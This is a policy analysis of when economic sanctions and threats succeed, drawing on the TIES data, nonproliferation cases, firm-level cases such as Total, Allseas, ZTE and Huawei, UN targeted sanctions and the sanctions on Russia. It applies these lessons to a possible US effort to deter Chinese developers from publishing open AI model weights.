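Some other results are relevant to a threat to withhold chips. Threats to restrict exports tended to succeed less often than other threats, while offering the target a reward alongside the threat tended to help. Each relationship had the same direction in nearly all the models but was statistically significant in only about half. Results for high-stakes issues conflict. Bapat and colleagues report that threats over matters such as weapons proliferation and military behaviour succeeded more often than others, whereas Morgan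 and Kobayashi, using a narrower list of issues and more recent data, found that they succeeded less often.

Neither alliance nor rivalry had a consistent effect at any stage, which is a problem for Drezner's theory of conflict expectations. The theory can explain why imposed sanctions work no better against allies, since an ally that is willing to concede should do so when threatened. But it also implies that threats against allies should succeed more often, and Bapat and colleagues did not find this. According to their survey of earlier work, Nooruddin had even found that American sanctions were less likely to succeed against allies. The theory could still be right, because formal alliances are a poor measure of what two governments expect of each other, but the larger dataset supports it less than Drezner's own tests did.

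### Coalitions and single senders

On the strict definition, sanctions by a coalition succeeded in 170 of 335 cases with a known outcome, or 51 percent. Single senders succeeded in 214 of 689, or 31 percent. Older studies, by contrast, had usually found that cooperation among senders did not help and might even do harm.

Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan had already found an advantage for coalitions in 2009, using the first version of TIES. They examined two explanations that scholars had offered for the older finding. The first is that each member of a coalition is tempted to let the others bear the cost while its own firms keep trading. An international institution can make desertion harder, and sanctions did succeed more often when one was involved. The second is that members with different aims may be unable to agree on what to accept from the target, particularly when a dispute covers several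 issues. But sanctions over several issues succeeded more often than those over one.

The 20-percentage-point gap comes from a simple comparison and probably overstates what a sender gains by finding partners. Countries may join a coalition because the demand is reasonable or the target is already isolated. In the regressions by Bapat and colleagues, having several senders made no consistent difference after controlling for other factors, but those factors included the cost to the target and the role of institutions. If coalitions succeed by raising the cost to the target, a regression that holds that cost constant won't show their contribution. It is likely that partners help when they make the sanctions hurt more or make them harder to evade, and that adding a country whose trade with the target is small achieves little.

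### Deterring nuclear weapons programmes

TIES still leaves out governments that never broke a rule because they feared the penalty. The best evidence about them comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977, Congress passed laws that cut off economic and military aid, with some exceptions, to countries that bought or sold technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. These laws were a standing threat to any country that might want a bomb.

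Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions worked mainly on governments that depended heavily on the United States and believed the threat. Their leaders considered the risk before starting a nuclear programme, and did not start one. The only governments that went ahead had little to lose, so the sanctions the United States imposed on them usually failed.

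For the study, Miller used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 to see whether dependence on the United States made a government less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. He also compiled a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. His later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), extends this research. According to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of reviews of the book, he measures dependence by a country's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops stationed there.

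Dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the laws took effect. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the author. In the doctoral thesis behind the article, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions accounts for most of this decline. The more recent programmes were in countries outside the American sphere of influence, such as Iran, Libya and North Korea.

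Sanctions against programmes already under way rarely worked, as the theory predicts. The book counts 3 successes in 22 cases, or 14 percent. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging sanctions by such cases to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets police write, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down. Miller expects imposed sanctions to work only when they surprise the target. A government may have started its programme before the threat was credible, or the sanctions may be heavier than it expected, as they were when many other countries joined the American measures against Iran.

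The obvious objection is that countries close to the United States had less need of a bomb. Bell (2023) lists alliances, arms transfers and troop deployments alongside sanctions among the tools Washington used to prevent proliferation, and Miller's measure of dependence includes some of the same things. A country that hosts American troops could lose them, but they also protect it. Comparing the years before and after the laws partly answers the objection, because the United States was already protecting its allies in the 1950s and 1960s, when several of them considered building nuclear weapons.

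The comparison is less useful for separating the effect of the laws from the effects of other events in the same decade. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export rules in the mid-1970s. Miller found much the same pattern when he accounted for which countries had joined the treaty. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of countries that had not joined, and that a statistical test could hardly tell a change in 1970 from one in 1976. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with the United States to keep both sides' allies from getting the bomb.

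These objections make it impossible to say how many programmes the threat of sanctions prevented, but they do not overturn the main finding. The pattern Miller describes would be hard to explain if sanctions had no effect. The reviewers disagree with him about much of the history, but they mostly accept that American sanctions helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Like Drezner, Miller worries about sanctions that a target cannot escape by complying. Miller (2019) recommends giving prompt, worthwhile relief when a country agrees to a bargain. He also recommends putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, instead of withholding relief until the country has changed its behaviour on many issues.

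### Taiwan

Taiwan is one of the few cases in which sanctions stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already running. It began work on a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964, more than ten years before Congress passed its sanctions laws, so it had little reason then to expect a penalty. It also depended heavily on the United States, which was bound by treaty to defend it, sold it weapons, bought many of its exports, and supplied its nuclear power stations.

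Under American pressure in 1976, Taiwan promised to stop extracting plutonium but continued in secret, so Pape counts the episode as a failure. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. The American government then pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor that had produced the plutonium. Taiwan did so and has never built a bomb.

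Whether the pressure worked therefore depends on when one judges the result. By 1977 it had produced a promise that Taiwan was already breaking, and by the end of 1988 it had ended the programme. Miller argues that Taiwan's leaders had underestimated the risk of sanctions and changed course when they saw that the threat was serious. That explains the concessions of 1976 and 1977 better than it explains Taiwan's behaviour over the following decade.

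Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, offers two other possibilities. Taiwan may have believed the threats all along but thought it could hide the work, or it may have feared that the United States would abandon it whether or not it complied. That fear was reasonable, because the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 to recognize Beijing and ended the defence treaty a year later. South Korea, which cancelled its French plutonium plant under similar pressure, kept its alliance and its American troops.

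The case suggests that even a very dependent target may keep doing what it promised to stop if it thinks nobody will notice, and that inspection or intelligence has to back up the threat. A ban on developing such models would have the same weakness, though a ban on publishing their weights would not.

### Nuclear tests as a closer parallel to publication

A nuclear programme takes years, which gives a government many chances to reconsider. A nuclear test is a single, public act that nobody can undo, and in those respects it is more like publishing a model's weights. The record of deterring tests is less encouraging. A 1994 American law required broad economic sanctions against any further country that tested a nuclear device, but India tested several in May 1998. The United States imposed the sanctions, warned Pakistan that it would face the same if it tested, and offered it aid and military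 equipment if it did not. Pakistan tested its own devices before the end of the month.

Both countries had spent decades and a great deal of money on their programmes by then, and Pakistan's main enemy had just tested a bomb. In Miller's terms, earlier threats had failed to deter these governments. The United States also gave later governments a reason to discount the penalty by starting to relax the sanctions within months and lifting most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

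Chinese developers of open models are in a similar position to the extent that they have already trained the models and built their businesses around releasing them. The Chinese government does not rely on American aid or troops, which made Taiwan and South Korea so vulnerable. The remaining forms of dependence in Miller's measure are trade and advanced chips, and a company that needs those chips may be easier to deter than the Chinese government.

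## 2005 to 2020: sanctions aimed at firms and banks

A company threatened with sanctions usually has an easier decision than a government. It compares the profit from one line of business with the possible loss of customers and suppliers in the sender's market and of the ability to borrow and pay in dollars. In the inequality for a target's decision, the benefit of defiance (B) becomes a sum of money that the company can estimate. The future cost of being seen to yield (F) is usually small, because a company has no territory to defend and its shareholders seldom reward it for holding out.

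Some companies are the main target of sanctions, as the Chinese telecoms manufacturers ZTE and Huawei were. Others are third parties that a sender threatens with secondary sanctions to isolate a country. Either way, the company may want to give in while its government wants it to resist.

### Banks and the dollar

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean clients. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. The Macau authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million of North Korean money. Banks elsewhere began dropping North Korean clients, although no law in their own countries required it.

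They did so because most dollar payments pass through accounts at American banks, even when both parties are foreign. A bank that loses those accounts can no longer serve most of its international customers. Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, notes that a Treasury warning was enough to make foreign bankers stop dealing with suspected terrorists. Banks had more reason to be careful after 2014, when the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, and regulators suspended part of its dollar business for a year.

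North Korea complied much less readily than the banks. It stayed away from talks about its nuclear programme, demanded its money back, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. It shut down its reactor in July 2007, after the United States had arranged the return of the frozen $25 million. The freeze may have given the United States something to trade, or it may only have delayed the agreement.

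### European companies in Iran

On May 8, 2018, President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, known as the JCPOA, and restored American sanctions. Many were secondary sanctions. *US Iran sanctions and countermeasures of the EU*, by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, describes the risks for a foreign company as ranging from fines to, in effect, exclusion from the American market.

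The French oil company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop phase 11 of South Pars, a gas field that Iran shares with Qatar. The contract was lawful at the time under French, EU and American rules. Total's May 2018 statement, *US withdrawal from the JCPOA*, sets out what the company could lose by staying. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project.

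Total had planned to invest an initial $1 billion. A 10 percent chance of losing its American assets would have meant an expected loss as large as that investment, without counting the possible loss of banks and shareholders. Total asked the United States for a waiver but, according to the German broadcaster DW, did not get one despite support from the French and European authorities. It formally withdrew in August 2018.

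That same month, the EU made it illegal for European companies to comply with listed American sanctions, as Total was doing, unless the European Commission authorizes it. EEAS's *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018), an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, gives August 7 as the starting date. The law also lets companies sue for damages that the sanctions cause them. The Commission can authorize compliance if defying the United States would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's. But the American law firm Steptoe pointed out that a company that complied while waiting for an answer would still be breaking EU law. If it kept trading with Iran in the meantime, it risked American penalties.

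Most large companies feared the Americans more. PSA, the maker of Peugeot cars, sold about 445,000 vehicles in Iran in 2017 and none in the United States, but it began suspending its Iranian ventures in June 2018. It hoped to return to the American market, and its banks already did business there.

Companies could often avoid the EU ban by giving a commercial reason for leaving, or none at all. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of an Iranian state bank in Germany. The contracts brought in about €2,000 a month, while Telekom's parent group earned roughly half its revenue in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2021 that a company need not give a reason for ending such a contract. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it was not. Even then, a court must consider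 whether continuing the contract would cost the company too much.

In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain also set up INSTEX, a payment channel meant to let companies trade without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Although governments could protect companies from a European court, they could not replace American customers or lenders.

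China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state company, was the next to leave South Pars. It took over Total's stake, which raised its own share to 80.1 percent. It suspended its investment in December 2018, and the trade publication Offshore Technology reports that Iran confirmed its departure on October 6, 2019. CNPC withdrew even though its owner, the Chinese government, opposed the American sanctions. China kept trading with Iran, however. For years it had sent many of its payments through the Bank of Kunlun, a CNPC subsidiary. The United States had cut the bank off from the dollar in 2012, so it had little more to fear from that penalty.

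The Iranian company Petropars then took over the project. In 2019 Iran's oil minister said Petropars could build the first part of the phase but lacked the technology for the second, the trade publication OGV Energy reported. Total had hoped to start deliveries in 2021 and to produce up to 2 billion cubic feet (about 57 million cubic metres) a day, according to Argus Media's *Iran to drill new phase at giant South Pars field* (2020). Production began two years late, in August 2023. The news service bne IntelliNews put the output from four wells at about 11 million cubic metres a day, which is about a fifth of the planned rate.

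Iran's government did not accept the broader agreement that Trump wanted, and in 2019 it began to exceed the 2015 agreement's limits on uranium enrichment. A dataset that counts cases, such as TIES, would record that refusal but omit the dozens of foreign companies that had done what the United States asked.

### The last 160 kilometres of Nord Stream 2

Nord Stream 2 was a pair of pipelines designed to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. A subsidiary of the Russian state company Gazprom owned the project, and the Swiss-Dutch contractor Allseas laid the pipe. The American government opposed the project, arguing that it would make Europe more dependent on Russia. In December 2019, Congress included sanctions on companies that supplied the pipe-laying ships in its annual defence bill.

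Two senators wrote to the head of Allseas that the company would face potentially fatal sanctions if it worked even one day after the president signed the bill. Allseas said in a statement on December 21 that it had stopped work in anticipation of the new law (Gardner and Zargham, *Allseas Suspends Nord Stream 2 Work*). Its two ships soon left the area. According to S&P Global (2020), 160 of the pipeline's 2,460 kilometres, or 6.5 percent, remained to be laid.

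The threat against Allseas could hardly have gone better, because the demand was clear, Allseas could meet it in a day, and the firm worked for oil and gas companies all over the world. The timing was partly luck. Denmark had taken much longer than the other countries on the route to grant a permit, and S&P Global concludes in another report that the sanctions would have been irrelevant if Denmark had been quicker.

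Five days after Allseas stopped, Russia's energy minister said that Russia would finish the pipeline itself, according to DW's *Russia can finish Nord Stream 2 'by itself'* (2019). One ship that could do the work, the Akademik Cherskiy, was in Nakhodka, on Russia's Pacific coast. Russian vessels started laying the last 6.5 percent of the route in December 2020, despite further American sanctions. Gazprom announced that the pipeline was complete in September 2021, 21 months after Allseas stopped.

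The pipeline never went into commercial service. Germany halted its certification on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Allseas had finished the pipeline on schedule, Germany might already have been receiving gas through it and found the decision harder. The delay may therefore have mattered more than it seemed to in 2021, but only because a finished pipeline, unlike a published model, still needs permission to operate.

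### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE and Huawei both made phones and network equipment in Shenzhen and depended on American technology. The United States cut both companies off from their American suppliers within 13 months of each other. ZTE settled in less than three months, but Huawei never did.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and obstructed the investigation. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion and promised to discipline the employees involved. The Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on exports to ZTE but suspended it on condition that the company complied with the agreement. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had paid 35 of those employees their full bonuses and lied about it, so the department activated the ban.

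ZTE used Qualcomm chips and Google's Android software in many of its phones, and American suppliers provided an estimated quarter or more of its components. On May 9, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. Xi Jinping appealed to Trump, who said publicly that he wanted to get ZTE back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department for ten years. The department lifted the ban on July 13. The Senate had voted to restore the ban, but Congress left that provision out of the final law.

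On May 16, 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei had bought about $11 billion of components from American companies the year before. Temporary licences reduced the effect at first. The department did more damage in 2020, when it extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's best chips, had earned about 14 percent of its 2019 revenue from Huawei. But it used American machines and sold most of its output to American customers, and it stopped deliveries to Huawei in September 2020.

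Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to keep the brand in business. But by 2024 Huawei's revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 level. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in early 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. That August, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

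The cases differ most obviously in what the United States demanded. ZTE was told to pay a sum of money, appoint new managers and accept monitors. Huawei faced criminal charges over its business in Iran and the alleged theft of trade secrets, while American officials argued that no Chinese company could safely build other countries' phone networks. Trump then suggested that Huawei might form part of a trade deal. Huawei could not have known which of these complaints it had to satisfy. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude in *How and when do sanctions work?* that targets are more likely to meet narrow demands than several vague ones.

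Huawei also had little reason to think that any concession would end the penalty. A company leaves the Entity List only if officials from several departments agree unanimously. Huawei could have paid a fine and dismissed its managers, but it would still have been a Chinese company. In September 2019 Ren offered to license its fifth-generation network technology to a Western company so that a competitor could emerge, but no deal followed. Two years later Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, settled her own case by admitting that she had misled a bank about business in Iran, but Huawei stayed on the list.

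Huawei was also better prepared. It designed many of its own chips, though it could not manufacture them, and it had a year's warning from ZTE's case. Its inventories grew by more than 70 percent in 2019. Biersteker and van Bergeijk observe that sanctions hurt most when they are unexpected, because a target that expects them can stockpile and look for new suppliers. They also find that about 40 percent of successful sanctions succeed in their first year. ZTE ran out of options in weeks, while Huawei had about 16 months between being listed and losing TSMC as a supplier.

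The Chinese government supported both companies. Xi negotiated a deal that let ZTE, which was partly state-owned, buy from its American suppliers again. The state helped Huawei, which says its employees own it, develop an alternative to relying on American suppliers. State-owned phone companies gave Huawei more than half of some of their largest network orders in 2020, a company backed by the Shenzhen government joined the group that bought Honor, and public money went into Chinese chip factories.

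The most important of these differences was probably that Huawei was offered no terms for lifting the restrictions. By late 2020 its position in advanced phone chips was almost as bad as ZTE's had been, and its stockpile was shrinking. If dependence alone decided such cases, Huawei should have been seeking a settlement by then. Because none was available, it spent its money on replacing American products. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, and Huawei's greater wealth would have made it harder to pressure whatever terms it was offered.

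American officials who wanted to weaken Huawei could still call the policy a success. Because of it, the company lost its place as the world's largest smartphone seller, which it had briefly held in 2020. But the policy succeeded only as denial, since Huawei had conceded nothing.

### Targeted sanctions in UN practice

While the United States was learning to use banks and suppliers to enforce sanctions, the United Nations was moving away from embargoes on whole countries. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had caused great hardship without removing Saddam Hussein. Targeted or "smart" sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, were supposed to hurt only a government's leading supporters, who would then press it to give way.

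*UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) summarizes the first systematic evaluation of the UN's targeted sanctions, which involved more than 50 scholars and officials and covered 23 countries or groups since 1991. Because some sanctions lasted over 20 years and changed over time, the researchers divided them into 63 episodes, each with its own combination of measures, targets and aims. They then judged each episode on up to three purposes: coercing the target to change its behaviour, constraining the target by making the behaviour harder or more expensive (which is close to denial), and signalling that the conduct breaches international norms.

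| Purpose | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercing | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constraining | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signalling | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Sanctions were effective in 22 percent of the 175 attempts at any of the three purposes. Biersteker acknowledges that this average counts sending a signal the same as changing behaviour, which is harder. The 10 percent for coercion is the figure to compare with the one-in-three rate in older studies, but it is based on only five successes.

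In one of the five, sanctions helped persuade Eritrea to stop sending arms to the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia. Sanctions more often constrained their targets than persuaded them. After 2001, UN sanctions almost entirely stopped al-Qaida from moving money across borders through ordinary banks, though the UN resolutions made no specific demands on the group's leaders. Sanctions on diamonds deprived the UNITA rebels in Angola of money they needed to keep fighting.

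The UN almost never relied on sanctions alone. Negotiations accompanied them in 97 percent of episodes, sanctions by individual countries in 63 percent, and military force in 55 percent. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of UN sanctions from that of other measures, a difficulty Hufbauer and Pape also faced. The side effects of UN sanctions included more corruption and crime in 69 percent of episodes and stronger authoritarian rule in 54 percent.

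UN sanctions did worst in the seven episodes meant to stop the spread of weapons, all in Iran and North Korea, where the researchers found them ineffective for every purpose. This is discouraging for efforts to control a dangerous technology, but the evaluation came before Iran's 2015 agreement, and Biersteker notes that many people credited the promise of suspending sanctions with an important role in those negotiations. The underlying database dates from 2013, and the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* page lists an update for 2025 and 2026.

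Drezner's 2011 review of the research on smart sanctions similarly found moderate evidence that they are more humane than broad trade sanctions, but none that they win more concessions. He thinks in many ways they do worse. In one study he cites, arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time. Financial sanctions did better when the United States wanted countries to tighten their money-laundering laws. They also hurt the economies of Iran and North Korea, but had not produced concessions by the time he wrote.

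Part of his explanation is that a smart sanction depends on a single mechanism. If a government can compensate its rich supporters, or they are too frightened to complain, nothing else in the sanction is likely to change its policy. Broader sanctions might also work through public unrest or a change of government. Smart sanctions remained popular because they cost the sender little and let it show that it was doing something. In *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Dursun Peksen puts the success rate of most targeted sanctions at about 20 percent, compared with about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions.

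The targets on UN lists were mostly rebels, officials and armed movements, and many had few assets abroad and risked their lives or their power by complying. This helps explain why these rates seem inconsistent with how quickly Total and Allseas gave in, since Total risked only a gas contract. A company with large interests in the sender's economy is a much more promising target than a general or a president, but the UN data contain almost no evidence about such companies. Nor can a success rate be estimated from the famous commercial cases, because companies that quietly ignored American threats are less well known.

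### Why senders go easy on their own firms

To deprive a target of goods, the government imposing sanctions (the sender) must first stop its own companies from selling them. Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, treat this as a problem of enforcement. In their model, a sender that has banned trade with the target must decide whether to punish its own firm for breaking the ban. If it does, the firm loses sales, which foreign competitors may take over, perhaps for good. A sender that worries about this may impose sanctions and then enforce them weakly.

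Sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firm supplies a moderate share of the target's market. If the share is small, the sender can enforce the law with little harm to its firm, but the target hardly notices because it buys nearly everything from others. If the share is large, losing the supplier would hurt the target badly, but enforcement would also hurt the sender's firm badly, so the target can expect leniency.

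A simple calculation, which is not Bapat and Kwon's own, shows why the middle is best. Let m be the share of the target's supplies that comes from the sender's firms, and suppose that the chance of enforcement is 1 − m, so that it falls as the firms have more to lose. The expected damage to the target is then proportional to

m × (1 − m)

This comes to 0.09 for a sender with 10 percent of the market, 0.25 for one with 50 percent, and 0.09 for one with 90 percent, so a sender with 90 percent does no better than one with 10 percent.

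Bapat and Kwon also conclude that senders tend to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success, and they test their model's implications on the TIES data. Their conclusion is consistent with the selection effect described in research on threats, in which the most vulnerable targets tend to give in before sanctions begin.

The treatment of Huawei fits the model fairly well. The Commerce Department kept renewing temporary licences for the company until August 2020. Between November 2020 and April 2021, after it tightened the rules, the department approved 113 licences for exports to Huawei worth $61 billion. Actual sales were lower, because suppliers do not ship everything a licence allows. Still, Huawei could keep buying American processors for laptops and for phones that ran on older networks, and American companies kept revenue that competitors might otherwise have taken.

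The ZTE ban may be an exception, because the department enforced it strictly even though it hurt American companies. Acacia Communications had earned about 30 percent of its revenue from ZTE, and its shares lost around a third of their value in a day. But the ban lasted only three months, and nobody knows how strictly the department would have enforced it for the full seven years.

Secondary sanctions are one way to reduce the problem Bapat and Kwon describe. If foreign competitors also have to stop selling, the sender's own companies lose less by obeying. The 2020 rule on chips made with American equipment, for example, stopped TSMC from supplying what American firms were barred from supplying. But secondary sanctions work only on competitors that need something from the sender, and they give those competitors a reason to reduce that need.

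The model implies that if the United States threatened to withhold chips from Chinese AI developers, Beijing would consider both the wording of the threat and the sales American chipmakers would lose. If those sales were large and other suppliers were ready to take them, Beijing could reasonably expect exemptions.

### When somebody else completes the act

Sanctions that drive a company out of a project delay the project for as long as the replacement needs to acquire the missing skills and equipment. Petropars had to develop a difficult gas field without foreign partners, and Russia had to bring in and prepare its own ships. The sanctions gained time because few organizations could do what Total and Allseas did.

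With an AI model, the delay would depend on when the developer gave in. If it gave in before training the model, a replacement would need chips, skilled staff and months of work. If it gave in after training, a state laboratory, an affiliate with no foreign business or a single employee with a copy could upload the weights in hours, even if the developer kept its promise to the sender.

A competitor could also publish a model. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, release strong open models, and a threat that deters a company with American customers may not deter one without them. Beijing could leave publication to the developer least exposed to American sanctions, much as it left payments for Iranian oil to a bank that the United States had already punished.

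Some of the possible replacements come from outside China. In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, Amazon's open model Ergo trailed the closed models by about 12 weeks more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi's weights and no other Chinese developer had released a comparable model, the open model available to the public would have been about 12 weeks less advanced. To keep a capability out of circulation for longer, a sender would have to stop every developer able to reach it, including those in its own country.

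## 2014 to 2025: sanctions against Russia and China

Stopping one Chinese developer from publishing a model achieves little if its competitors can publish theirs, so a government that wanted a lasting limit would probably have to pressure the Chinese government. Large economies are difficult targets because they can absorb losses and find other trading partners, as Russia has mainly done in recent years, or retaliate, as China has.

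### Threats that failed to deter Russia

In late 2013 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, warned Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, to expect economic sanctions and the use of force unless he rejected an agreement with the European Union. Yanukovych rejected the agreement. Protests then drove him from power, and in 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and incited fighting in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. A researcher who coded only Yanukovych's decision would have recorded a success at the threat stage.

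The United States and the EU responded with a series of sanctions meant to leave Putin a way to back down. Drezner recounts in *Lose-Lose* that Russia escalated the fighting instead. Former American officials have argued that threatening to cut Russia's banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, did work. Drezner thinks this is hard to verify and that any deterrence did not last.

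By the autumn of 2021 American intelligence had learned that Putin intended to widen the war, and Western leaders threatened sanctions over the following months. NATO's secretary general, the American secretary of state and President Joe Biden all issued warnings in December. In January 2022 Biden suggested that he might sanction Putin personally. Russia's economic officials told Putin that month that sanctions would do severe damage, but Russia invaded on February 24.

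Drezner doubts that any purely economic threat would have stopped Putin, who considered control of Ukraine his most important goal. In the inequality for a target's decision, p × C > B + F, the benefit of defiance (B) was enormous. Putin also had reasons to think the chance of sanctions (p) and their cost (C) were low. Since 2014 Russia had built up more than $600 billion in currency reserves, borrowed less abroad, reduced its use of the dollar and shifted trade towards China. Europe needed Russian gas. The French president was calling for a separate European dialogue with Moscow, and the German chancellor kept wavering over whether an invasion would mean the end of Nord Stream 2.

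The sanctions were harsher than Russia had expected. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which Russian officials had thought safe in Europe. A more specific threat might have frightened Putin more, but it would also have given Russia a reason to move the money. A government that threatens to cut off chips has the same problem, because the target can respond by stockpiling them.

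### The effect on Russia's economy

For a few weeks the sanctions seemed strong enough to change Russia's policy. The rouble fell from 75 to the dollar before the war to 143 on March 3, and the central bank raised its interest rate to about 20 percent. Some officials in Washington and Europe hoped that protesters and angry tycoons would make Putin stop the war. They soon gave up that hope, and by the spring they were describing the aim as denying Russia the means to fight.

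Forecasters had expected Russia's economy to shrink by 10 to 15 percent in the first year. It shrank by about 2 percent and then began to grow again. The government banned people from sending hard currency abroad, spent heavily to replace lost private demand, and arrested protesters. Russia also kept selling oil. The EU took almost a year to ban seaborne imports of Russian crude, and the G7 countries designed a price cap to reduce Russia's profits while keeping its oil on the world market.

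The economist Robin Brooks thinks this was the decisive mistake. In *Russia After Five Years of War* (2026), he argues that a blockade of Russian oil in 2022 would have caused a financial crisis and ended the war quickly. That is possible, but American sanctions crippled the economies of Iran and Venezuela, both weaker countries than Russia, without producing the concessions Washington wanted. Drezner expects that a blockade would also have been catastrophic for European economies, which is why Putin could reasonably doubt that anyone would try it.

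Russia's economy was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, but year-on-year growth had slowed to 0.9 percent, from 1.3 percent in the second quarter. Charter'97's *Russia's Economy Is Beginning To Stall Due To Ukrainian Attacks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, attributes the slowdown to strikes on refineries, ports and other industrial sites. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026), published in Kyiv on December 2, reports that Russian oil revenue surged after prices jumped, and that the budget was slightly in deficit.

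Russia's attempts to coerce Europe failed too. Russia repeatedly interrupted energy deliveries in 2022, blaming technical faults, but the EU kept supporting Ukraine. Each side was rich enough to bear the cost of the other's sanctions and cared enough about the war to do so.

### Trade diversion and sanctions busting

The best estimate of how much trade Russia lost comes from *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for this purpose, which explains trade between two countries by the size of their economies and the costs of trading with each other. Researchers can then estimate how far a sanction pushed trade below its expected level.

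They found that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with countries that imposed none. In the same model, the coefficient for the 2014 sanctions implies a fall of about 19 percent. Complete trade embargoes in the database reduced trade by about 64 percent. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese sanctions had the smallest. Effects also varied widely within the EU, whose members share a common set of sanctions but can add their own, as Poland did by banning all Russian coal. Swedish, Czech and Polish trade with Russia fell sharply, while Malta's seems to have risen.

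Some of the lost trade moved to countries that had not joined the sanctions. Economists call this trade diversion, and it can happen without deliberate policy. If Europeans stop buying Russian oil, for example, the price falls and Indian refiners buy more. But Yalcin and colleagues found that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than ordinary diversion would explain. Taken literally, their coefficients imply that trade was about 140 percent above the expected level with India, 40 percent with China and 23 percent with Turkey. They warn that these figures depend on the choice of comparison countries, although the ranking of the three does not. They suspect that the three governments deliberately made it easier to trade with Russia.

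In his 2015 book *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes between third countries that help a target for political reasons, often with aid, and those whose companies trade with it because sanctions have made that trade profitable. The second group can include the sender's friends. Dubai, for example, became a centre for trade with Iran while the United Arab Emirates was hosting American forces. Russia has had both kinds of help. North Korea supplied artillery, and Iran licensed Russia to build an improved version of an Iranian attack drone. India and China bought Russian oil at a steep discount.

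Yalcin and colleagues suggest that cheaper trade with these three countries might leave Russia better off overall. They did not estimate this, and the discounts on oil and the loss of Russia's gas market in Europe count against it. Russia can't send that gas to Asia until it builds new pipelines, which Drezner expects to take at least ten years.

Secondary sanctions can discourage sanctions busting. Felbermayr and colleagues cite Early's later work, which ranks them among the main causes of success. They also cite a study of Cuba, which found that pressure on third countries hurt the island more than the loss of American trade. Secondary sanctions work less well on chips than on payments. A few large banks handle most dollar transactions and have spent years learning to comply, but the world buys about a trillion chips a year, the American chip industry told reporters. Some of those chips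 have reached Russian weapons factories through the Caucasus, Central Asia and China. The chips used to train frontier models are far fewer and more expensive, so they should be easier to track.

### Success by goal, and the problem of unfinished cases

The sanctions on Russia, like many other cases in the Global Sanctions Database, have no final outcome yet. Of the 455 cases in which the sender cited human rights, about 40 percent are still in force. About another 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure. The success rate is therefore about 40 percent for all cases and 67 percent for finished ones.

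As with the unresolved cases in TIES, the first figure is probably too low and the second too high. About 5 percent of the sanctions that began in the 1950s are still in force. Senders have little reason to lift a travel ban or an asset freeze that does them almost no harm, so a case can stay open long after anyone expects a concession.
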